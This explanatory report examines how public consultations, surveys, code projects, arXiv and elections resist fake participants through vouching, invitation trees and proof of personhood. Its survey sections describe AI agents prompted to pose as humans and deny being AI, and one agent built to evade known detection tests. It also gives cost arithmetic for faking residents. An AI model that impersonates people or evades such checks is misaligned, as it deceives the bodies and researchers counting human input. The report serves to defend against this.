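# Vouching, Proof of Personhood and Fake Participants in Public Comments, Petitions and Online Deliberation

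## Fake participants and what AI agents change

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through one advocacy firm. The journalist Alison Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (2026) that district staff contacted 172 of the named senders and that, of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the emails.

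Public bodies that collect comments, signatures or debate contributions online usually treat each name as one person. In a Sybil attack, one actor exploits this assumption by taking part under many identities. A fake participant, or Sybil, is an identity that does not stand for a separate, consenting person. A system's Sybil resistance is how much it limits the number or influence of fake participants.

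### Why vouching alone cannot settle it

The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a short Microsoft Research paper by John Douceur about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another. These networks rely on redundancy, so if a file is stored on three machines and one is malicious, two good copies remain. But machines on the network can be identified only by the messages they send, so one machine can pose as three, leaving the file with only one real copy.

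A participant could learn that two names belong to different machines from a trusted agency that certifies it, from a test the participant runs, or from other participants who vouch for it. Douceur assumes there is no such agency and proves four small theorems about the other two methods.

The test has to require something that one machine could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit, but it also has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to pass. An attacker with, say, fifty times that machine's resources can therefore pass as fifty machines. Everyone must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use one machine to pass it for any number of identities, one after another.

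Vouching, where an existing participant records a statement that another is real or trustworthy, does not help much. Suppose the rule is to accept any name with vouches from *q* accepted participants. Once an attacker has *q* fakes inside, those fakes can vouch for any number of others. If honest participants run their checks at different times, even the weakest attacker can also show a different name to each group of *q* checkers in turn. With 3,000 honest participants and a rule of three vouches, one machine can get 1,000 names accepted this way.

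Without a central authority, a network can rule out invented identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone checks everyone else at the same time, and acceptance requires more vouches than there are bad participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network. The result still stands, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites it alongside a later theorem by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation score that treats all participants alike is immune to invented identities, though some scores that count trust outward from a chosen starting point are.

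The result needs adjusting before it applies to people. Douceur's participants are machines with nothing to lose, whereas a person who vouches for a stranger may risk a friend's respect or the right to invite anyone else. Some communities rely on that risk. Those that admit members only by invitation can keep an invitation tree, a record of who invited whom. A web of trust is a network of vouches in which members accept a stranger if enough chains of vouches lead to that person. In both, fake participants can vouch for each other freely, so the hard part for an attacker is getting an attack edge, which is a link, such as a vouch or friendship, from a real participant to a fake one.

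Douceur also counts the bodies that assign internet addresses as authorities, because a system that tells users apart by address relies on those bodies, even if its designers didn't intend it. He warns that such a system can lose its protection when the addressing rules change for unrelated reasons.

### What free names cost everybody else

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), published a year before Douceur's paper, approached the problem through economics. In its model, players meet at random in repeated rounds and each choose to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the record of every name. If names are fixed and players stay long enough to care about later rounds, full cooperation is stable, because others punish a cheater in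 the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can take the 2, drop the name and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well.

In theory, the players could sustain cooperation by agreeing that a single act of cheating ends it for all of them, but in practice one mistake or one vandal would then bring down the whole community. Friedman and Resnick prove that once a small share of players makes mistakes or enjoys wrecking things, no arrangement does substantially better than making newcomers put up with bad treatment until they have earned a record. So where anyone can freely take a new name, even honest newcomers face distrust. This is a problem for a public consultation, which especially hopes to hear from residents who have never commented before, because they have no more of a record than a fake participant.

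An entry fee would let a community trust newcomers, but it turns away people for whom taking part is worth less than the fee. Friedman and Resnick preferred free pseudonyms that can't be replaced. A certifier grants each person one pseudonym per arena, without connecting it to their true identity. Proof of personhood, a check that an account belongs to a human being who holds no other account in the system, has the same aim today. One form is the personhood credential, a digital token that proves its holder is one real person without revealing which one. The credential produces a nullifier, a code that shows when someone uses the credential twice in one place but doesn't let anyone link its use across places.

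### Invented people, borrowed names and delegated voices

An invented person does not exist, and somebody made up both the name and the opinion. A borrowed name belongs to a real person who never agreed, and a comment filed under it is a misattributed comment. Three of the five people who answered the South Coast regulator described something like this. A delegating person is real and agrees to take part, but lets software write the submission or even file it.

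Fake participants are either invented or use a real person's name without consent. Someone who delegates is not a fake participant if they appear only once. Senders in a mass comment campaign, where one group organises many identical or similar comments, are not fake participants either if they agreed to take part. Whether software wrote the text is a separate question from whether the sender consented. The chief executive of the firm behind the South Coast emails denies that it used AI in that campaign, but even if that is true, the three people who had never heard of their letters did not consent to them.

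The check a public body should run depends on which case it faces. Looking up a name in a register exposes an invented person but not a borrowed name, because the name's real owner is in the register. Contacting the owner exposes the borrowing. Neither check detects a person who has delegated their participation, because that person will confirm the submission.

Survey researchers worry about that person most. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) write in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that the people who set AI agents on surveys are mostly ordinary participants hoping to earn a few dollars. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants from Prolific, a paid survey platform, copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Pasting does not prove that a model wrote the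 text. Model-written answers are a problem for a psychologist who wants to measure how people think, but they may not matter to a regulator who wants to know whether a resident objects to a rule.

The harder question is how much the person delegated to the agent. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* distinguishes an agent that acts as a person, one that acts on a person's behalf, and one that acts instead of a person and substitutes its own judgment. Someone who tells an agent to "comment on local issues for me" has agreed to let it comment, but perhaps not to the opinion it submits. Renting out a verified account is murkier still. The account holder exists and agreed to the deal, but the opinion belongs to whoever rents the account, and if one person rents fifty accounts, the effect is the same as inventing fifty people.

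### The attacker's arithmetic

An attack pays when

*n* × *c* < *V*

where *n* is the number of fakes the attacker needs, *c* is the cost of one accepted fake, and *V* is what the outcome is worth to the attacker. The cost *c* has three parts: the account, the proof of identity if the system demands one, and believable behaviour for as long as the system is watching.

AI agents mainly affect the cost of producing a fake participant's behaviour. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as opening an account and posting over weeks, with little human help. An attacker used to have to pay a person to do these tasks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats.

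Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer stands to gain $40,000 if a city's online consultation seems to favour a rezoning. The developer needs 500 fake residents who post now and then for three months. Each account costs $0.30. Keeping one resident plausible costs $100 for a hired writer (five hours at $20 an hour) or $1 of computing for an AI agent. If the city asks for proof of identity, getting each fake resident past the check costs another $100.

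| | Account | Identity | Behaviour | One fake | 500 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers, no identity check | $0.30 | $0 | $100 | $100.30 | $50,150 |
| Agents, no identity check | $0.30 | $0 | $1 | $1.30 | $650 |
| Hired writers, identity check | $0.30 | $100 | $100 | $200.30 | $100,150 |
| Agents, identity check | $0.30 | $100 | $1 | $101.30 | $50,650 |

Before agents, the city needed no defense because paying writers cost more than the prize was worth. Agents cut that cost to $650. The identity check restores the protection, but the city now depends almost entirely on it. The attack would be profitable again if the price of beating the check fell below $78.70, or if 394 fakes were enough to succeed.

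AI agents mostly do not make false identities easier to obtain. But DiResta points out that language models can now generate images of identity documents good enough to beat checks that only ask for an upload. Easier text generation does not make it easier to beat a check that requires someone to appear in person.

### What an account costs

Accounts have a market price. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell those codes openly. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index of the daily price of these codes in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The averages below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The right-hand column multiplies them by 20,000, roughly the size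 of the South Coast flood.

| Country of the phone number | One verification | 20,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $98,600 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $64,800 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5,200 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1,600 |

The researchers attribute the Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. The buyer gets an account that has passed a phone check, which falls far short of proving identity. The actual cost can also be higher than the table suggests. When the team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one big vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. A buyer who had to pay for failures would spend nearly five times the list price per verified account with the first vendor.

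A high national price protects only a system that requires a national number. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, notes that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. On WhatsApp and Telegram the number is visible, so an influence campaign has to buy local numbers. Prices for the two platforms rose by an average of 15% and 12%, respectively, in the month before national elections. Phone companies are in effect an authority in Douceur's sense, but a weak one for this purpose, since a single SIM card can be used on hundreds of platforms.

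### Whether behaviour still gives agents away

The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from opinion surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an artificial respondent on OpenAI's o4-mini model. For each run, it was assigned a random age, race, income, education, party and state in line with census figures. It remembered its earlier answers and followed one general prompt of about 500 words. On 20 standard attention checks, each run 300 times, it made 10 errors, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for nearly everyone else, such as reciting the Constitution. When asked to type 17 if human and the first digits of pi if not, it typed 17 every time. A completed survey cost about $0.05, compared with a typical payment of $1.50.

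Westwood calculated that only 10 to 52 artificial respondents could have changed which candidate led in a national poll of about 1,600 people. The calculation used seven polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign.

To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without having the software work through the survey page, so the 99.8% is good evidence about the content of the answers but weak evidence about how an agent moves and types. The poll calculation assumes that the fake respondents are already in the sample. An attacker would first have to get accounts onto the panel and then have the pollster select them. Westwood thinks polls that draw their samples from street addresses are probably immune.

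Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the danger and conflate distinct risks. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of the reply's co-authors works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covered another study, also co-written by Prolific employees, which concluded "not yet".

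The most careful study so far had no such tie among its listed affiliations. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, on commercial and custom-built agents, and on respondents from seven platforms. The five tests that worked used typing rhythm, reverse shibboleths (tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people), obedience to instructions that only software could see (two tests), and a score from Google's reCAPTCHA. Flagging anyone who failed at least one of the five caught 2.4% of the real people, every commercial agent running on simple instructions, and every agent from six experts who had tried to avoid detection without knowing the tests. The share of platform respondents flagged ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at a service that draws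 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

So the content of an agent's answers no longer gives it away, though the way it answers often still does. One more agent complicates this, because the tests never detected its final version, although it did not attempt reCAPTCHA. Its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. The agent took 22.5 minutes where people took 8.2, and it cost $6.23 a survey when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues find this reassuring, since nobody would make money that way, but that assumes *V* is $1. Someone who wants to move a poll may value a response more highly, and 52 completed surveys would cost them $324, before the cost of the accounts.

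Agents also differ in whether they disclose that they are AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that agents running in a web browser often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people. Westwood's agent hid that it was AI and answered the survey, because its prompt told it to play a person. Asking "are you an AI?" will therefore catch participants who casually hand a survey to an agent, but hardly anyone who means to deceive.

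The survey most like a public consultation is a small one about foot care that anybody with the link could answer. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (2026) reports that the survey collected 32 responses in its first three weeks and that the count jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI was involved in most of the responses.

A public body would struggle to use the tests that work, because they need a web page that records every keystroke, and the South Coast comments came by email. Flagging pasted text would also flag residents who drafted their comment in a word processor or used a campaign group's wording. And if an agency had to explain why it set a comment aside, it would reveal its test, and the last agent got through because it knew the test.

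## Invitation trees

An agency that cannot tell real residents from fake ones by their behaviour could let existing participants decide whom to admit. Communities with an invitation tree do this and record who invited whom, going back to the founders. Moderators who find a fake account can then look up who invited it and whom it has invited.

### How Lobsters uses its tree

Lobsters, a site where programmers share and discuss links, opened on 3 July 2012. A newcomer needs an invitation from a member, every profile shows who invited that person, and anyone can read the moderators' log. According to *Lobste.rs*, a marketing blog's guide to the site, Lobsters' narrow subject and slower front page can produce calmer, more technical discussion. The founder was still proud of the invite tree, although Lobsters had not grown as hoped (Stein, 2023).

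Stein handed the site over in 2017 to its present administrator, who goes by pushcx and describes the change in a post called *Lobsters*. pushcx maintains the site in regular live broadcasts. *Streaming*, the log of those broadcasts, gives the reason for invitations as "huge spam, every week, forever". One spam bot without an account has tried for months to submit stories, at up to 200 attempts a second. The invitation requirement stops it from posting, but the server still has to answer its requests.

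The tree also helps with accounts that get in. In the broadcast *Very obvious or very obviously nefarious* (2024), pushcx called it very useful against all kinds of abuse. Because of invitations, Lobsters can use simpler defences against voting rings (groups of accounts that upvote each other's links) than Hacker News, a similar site with open registration. In one case, a member exploited a security flaw to scrape other members' personal data and threatened to publish it. The moderator looked up the inviter, found that the account only promoted an AI security scanner, and banned users and web domains together.

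Inviters can also lose privileges. Moderators at Lobsters can switch off a member's invitations. On Tildes, a discussion site that also used invitations, *A building block for the trust system* warns that members who keep inviting troublemakers could lose the right to invite, or their own accounts. But inviters can only supervise people whose conduct they can see. A Lobsters member complained in *Comments of people you've invited* (2026) that it was hard to tell whether their invitees behaved well. That month, in *My Accomplishment as a Programmer Is Learning to Copy and Paste* (2026), pushcx described trying to turn invitations into a kind of mentorship, with messages to inviters when moderators delete an invitee's posts. A few weeks earlier, *What's the over-under on this being vibecoded?* (2026) included a to-do note to name the inviter whenever the software alerts moderators about a new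 user. So even at Lobsters, after thirteen years, people still did much of this tracing by hand.

Moderators can also check who else a troublesome user's inviter has invited. Mastodon, a social network of many independently run servers, shows a server's administrator who invited each account. One participant in *A system allowing existing user to vouch for new invitees* describes making this check whenever somebody causes trouble.

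It is harder to decide what to do with the rest of the branch. In *Brainstorming Trust System Ideas*, Tildes member toly proposed that banning an inviter should demote everyone that person had invited until they earned a reputation of their own. Another member asked whether the people those invitees had invited would also be left without a sponsor. If so, one ban could send many blameless people looking for new sponsors. Otherwise, anyone who agreed to sponsor one of the direct invitees would also take on the risk of that person's invitees.

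An invitation tree can also lead people to blame the wrong person. pushcx has seen people join, go quiet and return years later to promote a start-up, by which time the invitation is poor evidence about them. In December 2025, Lobsters was dealing with spam from stolen accounts, whose inviters had vouched for the original owners and not the spammers. The public link between members and their inviters can harm honest members too. After harassment away from the site, a few asked pushcx to remove their inviter's name, but the software had no way to do it.

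### Invited people who post machine-written text

An invitation does not show that a member writes their own posts. According to pushcx's log, Lobsters added a "vibecoding" tag in April 2025 for stories about programming by prompting an AI. That month pushcx also searched the database for invisible characters that might mark text from ChatGPT, but gave up because of character encoding problems. A ban on AI output came up in July 2025, and a guideline was still an early draft in May 2026. Some members who saw a warning about the vibecoding tag deleted the tag and posted anyway. After the site began removing the submission form for these members, such evasions fell from about two a week to perhaps one. The drop looked promising to pushcx, who thought the numbers were too small to be sure.

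Moderators can also be wrong in the other direction. In *Banned on Lobsters*, antonmedv (2026) describes losing the right to submit links to his own blog after a moderator took his sarcastic comment as an admission that an AI had written a post. He says he wrote it himself. The moderators also complained that he promoted his own work too often, so the comment may not have been the only reason for the ban. His place in the invitation tree didn't help him, because everyone agreed that he was a real person.

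### Bluesky, OiNK and the price of an invitation

Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, used invitations for about a year. In *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*, Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues (2024) date its private beta to February 2023 and report over 3 million registered users a year later. Each user received one invitation every two weeks, according to Dexerto's *Twitter/X rival Bluesky finally opens to the public*. If every account had used every invitation at once, the total would have doubled 26 times in a year, and a single founder could have led to 67 million accounts. So the ration did little to cap the size of the network, and most invitations must have gone unused.

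Bluesky's announcement, quoted in Silicon Republic (2024), described the codes as a way to manage growth while it built moderation tools. The company never presented them as proof that users were real. *How Bluesky's Invite Tree Could Become A Tool*, Matthew Lane's Techdirt article, reports that people whose invitees misbehaved often wanted to help put things right. Lane also worried about inviters being held responsible for their invitees. A troll can provoke someone while staying within the rules, and when that person hits back, that person's inviter shares the blame. Lane expected marginalised groups to suffer most from this.

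Bluesky dropped its invite codes on 6 February 2024. PYMNTS's *Bluesky Nears 4 Million Users After Dropping Invite-Only Requirement* reports nearly 800,000 new users on the first day, while other counts exceed a million. By mid-November the total was 15 million, according to ABC News' *What is Bluesky, the fast-growing social platform welcoming fleeing X users?*. Dropping the codes doesn't explain all of this growth, since many of the newcomers were leaving X. The figures also count accounts without showing how many were fake.

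OiNK, a music file-sharing community, was much stricter. Members earned invitations by taking part in ways the community valued, and a bad invitee lowered the inviter's standing. Lane, a former member, had to promise to read the rules, and the person who invited him checked in on him afterwards. This worked between people who did not know each other's legal names. It probably helped that members could lose access to music they could hardly find elsewhere. OiNK never tried letting people join without an invitation, because police closed the site in 2007.

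An attacker who can't earn an invitation can try to buy one, or buy an account that can already invite others. The trade in accounts is better documented than the trade in invitations. In abnercoimbre's Lobsters thread *Proposing Botwatch*, a member called icefox pointed out that people farm accounts and sell them to spammers. Geerling's *I almost got banned from Hacker News* quotes an email from that site's moderator about a criminal service that steals members' accounts and uses them to sell upvotes and comments. An established account keeps its history when it is sold or stolen, and the inviter may never learn that someone else controls it.

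### When the gate is a written application

Some communities ask strangers to introduce themselves instead. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer who blogs as aphyr, helps run a Mastodon server for about 600 queer leather enthusiasts. Applicants write a sentence or two about themselves and their connection to the scene. In almost six years only a handful of spammers got through.

In 2025 an account called mrfr submitted a fluent application that named specific interests and mentioned consent. Kingsbury found it slightly machine-like, but no more so than some applications from real people, and approved it. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement for a market research report on graphene batteries. Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers, with an application tailored to each. The one for a seven-user server for odd online art mentioned a love of experimental art,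 and the one for a nihilist-themed server mentioned existential reflection. Kingsbury suspects that a language model read each server's description and wrote the application, though the company had not replied to a phone call about it.

Moderators spotted this campaign because it reused one name and linked to one website. Kingsbury expects later attackers to avoid these mistakes and to have their accounts chat about ordinary hobbies before selling anything. The application used to work because a person had to read about a tiny community and write something suitable, which took more effort than a link on a 600-member server was worth. It now takes almost no effort. An invitation requirement is harder to get past because an applicant also needs a member's goodwill, although an agent could spend a few weeks befriending a member online.

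In a reply to Kingsbury, Tim Bray wrote that the Mastodon server CoSocial charges members $50 a year, and doubted that any existing spam business could survive that. This seems right for link spam. But the hypothetical developer who needed 500 fake residents to win $40,000 would pay $25,000 in fees and $650 for accounts and agents, and still make a profit.

### How long a bad branch lasts

Suppose that every account may invite one more each month, and that an attacker obtains a single invitation. The branch doubles monthly and after a year holds 2¹² = 4,096 accounts. Suppose also that moderators have a fixed chance *p* of catching any one account in a given month, and that catching one leads them to remove the entire branch. A branch of *n* accounts then survives the month with probability

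(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Accounts in the branch | Survives a month, *p* = 1% | Survives a month, *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 72% | 97% |
| 256 | 8% | 77% |
| 4,096 | practically never | 2% |

If each account has a 1% chance, *p*, of being caught, an attacker's branch is unlikely to grow far past a hundred accounts. If *p* is 0.1%, the branch will probably reach 256. AI agents lower *p* because they can keep every account active in a dull, plausible way. The mrfr account was exposed within hours only because it was there to advertise. A fake resident created only to support a rezoning next spring doesn't need to post anything suspicious before then.

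The calculation also assumes, in the moderators' favor, that they find the top of the branch, the attack edge where a real member let in the first fake. Half the accounts in a branch that grows like this have invited nobody, so if moderators remove only the account they caught and everything below it, they take out an average of five accounts from a branch of 256. To remove the rest, they have to trace the invitations upward and decide at each step whether the inviter is another fake or a careless real person. If they stop too low, they leave most of the fakes in place, and if they go one step too high, they remove a real member and everyone that member invited.

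An attacker can also avoid large branches, for example by buying 64 invitations and splitting 256 fakes into branches of four. If each fake had a 1% chance of being detected each month, moderators would find two or three branches a month and remove about ten accounts. If all 256 fakes were in a single branch, moderators would have a 92% chance of finding it within a month and would then remove them all.

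This shifts the defence from detecting fakes to the price of an invitation. The developer's 500 fake residents, in branches of four, would need 125 invitations, and the attack would be profitable if each cost less than about $315. If moderators could force the developer to buy a separate invitation for every fake, the break-even price would fall to $78.70. Network analysis addresses the same weakness by trying to limit how many fakes one attack edge can bring in.

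### Why a public consultation cannot start from a tree

An invitation tree shows who is responsible for inviting each account, but it does not prove that two accounts belong to two people. A member can use a second email address to invite himself, and the record will look the same as if he had invited a friend. The tree also doesn't show when someone rents out an account. A few duplicate accounts do little harm to a discussion of programming on Lobsters, but a body that counts participants cannot tolerate them.

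Slow growth is another obstacle. If the South Coast air district invited 1,000 of its 17 million residents and each participant invited one more person every month, a two-month comment period would end with 4,000 participants. Reaching everybody would take more than 14 months, even if the number doubled every month. Somebody would also have to choose the first thousand. People invite friends, who tend to share their views, and in a dispute over gas heaters neither side has any reason to invite the other. New residents who know nobody would not be invited.

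Stricter vouching would shut out more people. Kingsbury considered admitting only applicants who had met a moderator in person, but saw that this would exclude those who most needed the forum, including people who are closeted, isolated or living under repression. A public body that published its invitation tree, as Lobsters does, would also reveal who knows whom, which people commenting on some issues may have reasons to hide from an employer or landlord.

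Lobsters can ban a careless inviter because nobody has a right to post there. A city that did the same would be silencing a resident for what an acquaintance did, but without the penalty, residents would have little reason to be careful about whom they invited.

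## Endorsement of newcomers: code projects, arXiv and polling stations

On Lobsters, an invitation gives a member access to the whole site for as long as they stay. Under other schemes, newcomers need an established participant to vouch for them only before a particular act, such as submitting code, posting a research paper or casting a ballot. A public body could copy these schemes without first building a community.

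### Vouch and the flood of machine-written code

Open-source software projects publish their code and accept changes from strangers. On GitHub, the best-known site for such projects, a stranger proposes a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or closes. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp and created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch. Writing as mitchellh in *Vouch*, he argued that for over 20 years the effort of understanding a codebase had kept out most bad contributions, and that AI tools had removed that effort. Written applications stopped working as a filter on Kingsbury's Mastodon server in much the same way.

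A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file with one username per line. A minus sign in front of a name marks a denounced user, and a reason can follow. When someone opens a pull request, a script looks up the name and reports the user as vouched, denounced or unknown. The project decides what happens next, and can automatically close pull requests from everyone it doesn't know or only from denounced users. People with write access (permission to change the project's files directly) skip the check and can vouch for a newcomer by replying "vouch" to something the newcomer has posted. Hashimoto leaves all other rules to the projects because, he says, he is not "the value police for the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

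One project can also import another's list and automatically welcome anyone the other's maintainers trust. *Show HN*, by a programmer called rosslazer, goes further and describes a crawler that collects Vouch files from across GitHub and scores each user. Vouches count for more if they come from projects with many stars, which are bookmarks that any GitHub user can leave. The programmer's next step was to let projects use this data to approve contributors automatically. But an attacker with enough accounts could star their own project and then vouch for themselves from it. Because the score doesn't start from any trusted project, it has the weakness that Cheng and Friedman proved for reputation scores that treat all participants alike.

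Ghostty and the Vouch project itself both use Vouch. The *Vouch* page on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists 3,024 stars and 45 copies made by other developers, but these figures measure interest better than use. Hashimoto describes the system as experimental in its documentation and gives no figures on how many bad pull requests it has stopped or how many good contributors it has put off, so the case for Vouch still rests more on his reasoning than on results.

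Tangled, a code site built on the same protocol as Bluesky, added its own version in spring 2026, according to *2026-18* (2026), one of its developers' weekly notes. The following week's notes, *2026-19* (2026), describe an improvement. When a pull request arrives, Tangled suggests that the recipient vouch for or denounce its author, and it attaches the pull request to the record so that others in the recipient's circle can judge the work for themselves. This is better than a bare name on a list, but a good pull request is evidence about the code, and much weaker evidence about who wrote it or what they want.

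### A persona that earned its trust

The XZ Utils attack shows how much that gap can matter. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems, and a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events from public records. An account in the name of Jia Tan sent its first patch, a harmless one, in October 2021 and kept contributing. In spring 2022, other accounts with little history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to take on another maintainer. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and soon handled releases too.

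Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a hidden backdoor that would have let its maker run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard tool for remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it on 29 March 2024 after investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then the backdoor had reached test and frequently updated versions of several Linux systems, but not the main stable ones.

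Vouch would not have stopped the xz backdoor. Jia Tan did useful work for two years, so any maintainer would have been happy to vouch for the account. Once it had write access, it would have been exempt from the check and could have vouched for others. Checking the accounts that pressed Collin might have helped more. They looked like several independent users but were probably fake participants working with Jia Tan. They only wrote emails, so nobody had a reason to check them.

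Hashimoto built Vouch to stop careless people who send a lot of bad code, not patient attackers. Until recently, a patient attack required a skilled programmer to keep up a persona for more than two years. An AI agent that writes useful patches could now do much of that work for several personas at once.

### arXiv stops trusting email addresses

arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg set up in 1991, publishes research papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators look briefly at each submission. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explains that the site originally ran on reputational risk, because its early users were professionals who would lose standing by posting bad work. Moderators still look more closely at new authors.

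Until 21 January 2026, a first-time author with an email address from a recognised university or research institute could usually post to arXiv without anyone's approval. Jones (2026) reports that first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. People who have already posted in that section are exempt. According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's help page for mathematicians, newcomers can still be endorsed automatically, but only if they have an institutional address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author already submitted to arXiv.

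A newcomer who starts an arXiv submission receives a request to forward to a possible endorser, and one endorsement is enough. arXiv expects the endorser to know the person or look at the paper, but not to check the results. An endorser must have written several papers in the field that are between three months and five years old. These requirements slow the doubling that invitations allow, because a fake author who gets in has to publish several papers and wait three months before admitting another. Endorsements are private between the endorser and arXiv's administrators, unlike the public invitation tree at Lobsters.

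Singh (2025) describes how Ginsparg came to distrust the email rule. On a hike, his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced a professional-looking paper and instructions for submitting it to arXiv, and it recommended registering with an institutional address. Such addresses were already weak evidence, since alumni and hospital staff have them too. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that many of the fraudulent submissions were AI-generated. He said the new rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish.

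Submissions have kept growing since then. The 2025 figure below comes from Singh and the October 2026 figure from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The others come from arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026).

| Month | Submissions | Rule for first-time authors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | Institutional email or endorsement |
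| September 2024 | 20,569 | Institutional email or endorsement |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 | Institutional email or endorsement |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | Endorsement, with few exceptions |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | The same, plus a cap on every author |

Monthly submissions rose by 55% in the year the rule took effect, though they might have risen even faster without it. The source of the problem also seems to have changed. In 2025 Ginsparg mainly blamed new submitters rather than long-time contributors. In October 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors was submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, as Gault (2026) reports. Endorsement doesn't address this problem, because it checks a person once and doesn't limit how many papers that person then submits.

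On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every author to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap. October's record submission total doesn't show that the cap failed, since October has one more day than September and the daily average rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the cap either way. The cap also relies on endorsement, because it limits accounts and so limits people only if a second account is hard to get.

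CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that the rejection rate had also risen and that the number of papers held back for checking had risen faster, though it gave no percentages. Authors who leave unchecked machine output in a paper, such as references to works that don't exist, now risk a year's suspension. Sigurðsson also described people with no connection to a large research collaboration who listed it as an author without telling it. Endorsement can't prevent this, because it covers only the person who submits the paper.

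### Voters who vouch for voters

Elections have used vouching for much longer. In Minnesota, people can register at the polling place on election day. Someone without proof of address can still register if a voter from the same precinct swears to personally knowing that the newcomer lives there. One voter can vouch for up to eight people, down from 15 before the legislature lowered the limit in 2013. Someone who needed a voucher can't vouch for anyone else that day. Staff of residential facilities such as nursing homes can vouch for any number of residents.

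Canada had stricter rules. In the 2011 federal election, a voter with identity documents could vouch for only one other person in the same polling division, and the person vouched for could not vouch for anyone else. About 120,000 people voted this way.

In Etobicoke Centre, a Toronto district, the Conservative candidate won that election by 26 votes. The defeated Liberal went to court over mistakes in the paperwork. A judge set aside 79 votes and annulled the result, but the Supreme Court of Canada restored it in October 2012 in a four-to-three decision. The majority held that qualified citizens should not lose their votes because of clerical mistakes alone.

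Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, then asked Harry Neufeld, a former chief electoral officer of British Columbia, to find out how often officials broke the rules. His 2013 compliance review, based on a sample of polls from 2011, estimated serious errors in 12% of election-day registrations and 42% of vouching cases. The errors affected about 1.3% of all election-day votes, or more than 165,000, an average of over 500 in each of the 308 districts. Vouching accounted for roughly 50,000 of the affected votes.

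The minister for democratic reform, Pierre Poilievre, cited the 42% when he proposed to abolish vouching. He argued that an election is not protected when officials so often ignore procedures meant to prevent fraud. Neufeld objected that his report had found poor record-keeping and no evidence of fraud. He had recommended simplifying the procedures and letting more voters prove their address with the voter information card that Elections Canada mails to every registered voter. Brad Butt, a Conservative MP, told Parliament that he had seen people collect discarded cards so that others could vote with them, but he later withdrew the claim.

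Neufeld was right that an incomplete form does not show that anybody voted illegally, but it also weakens the evidence that nobody did. Officials can enforce the limit of one vouch per person only if they record who vouched for whom; otherwise nobody can find a person who vouched at three polling stations. The review therefore gives little evidence of how many false vouches there were in 2011, and more evidence of whether the scheme could have caught them.

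Canada's Parliament ended vouching for identity in the Fair Elections Act of 2014. After heavy criticism of the bill, the government accepted an amendment that let voters who could prove their identity but not their address have another voter attest to the address. The Elections Modernization Act of 2018 brought back vouching for both identity and address. Each voter can again vouch for only one person, though care home staff are exempt from this limit.

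### Caps, penalties, expiry and spread

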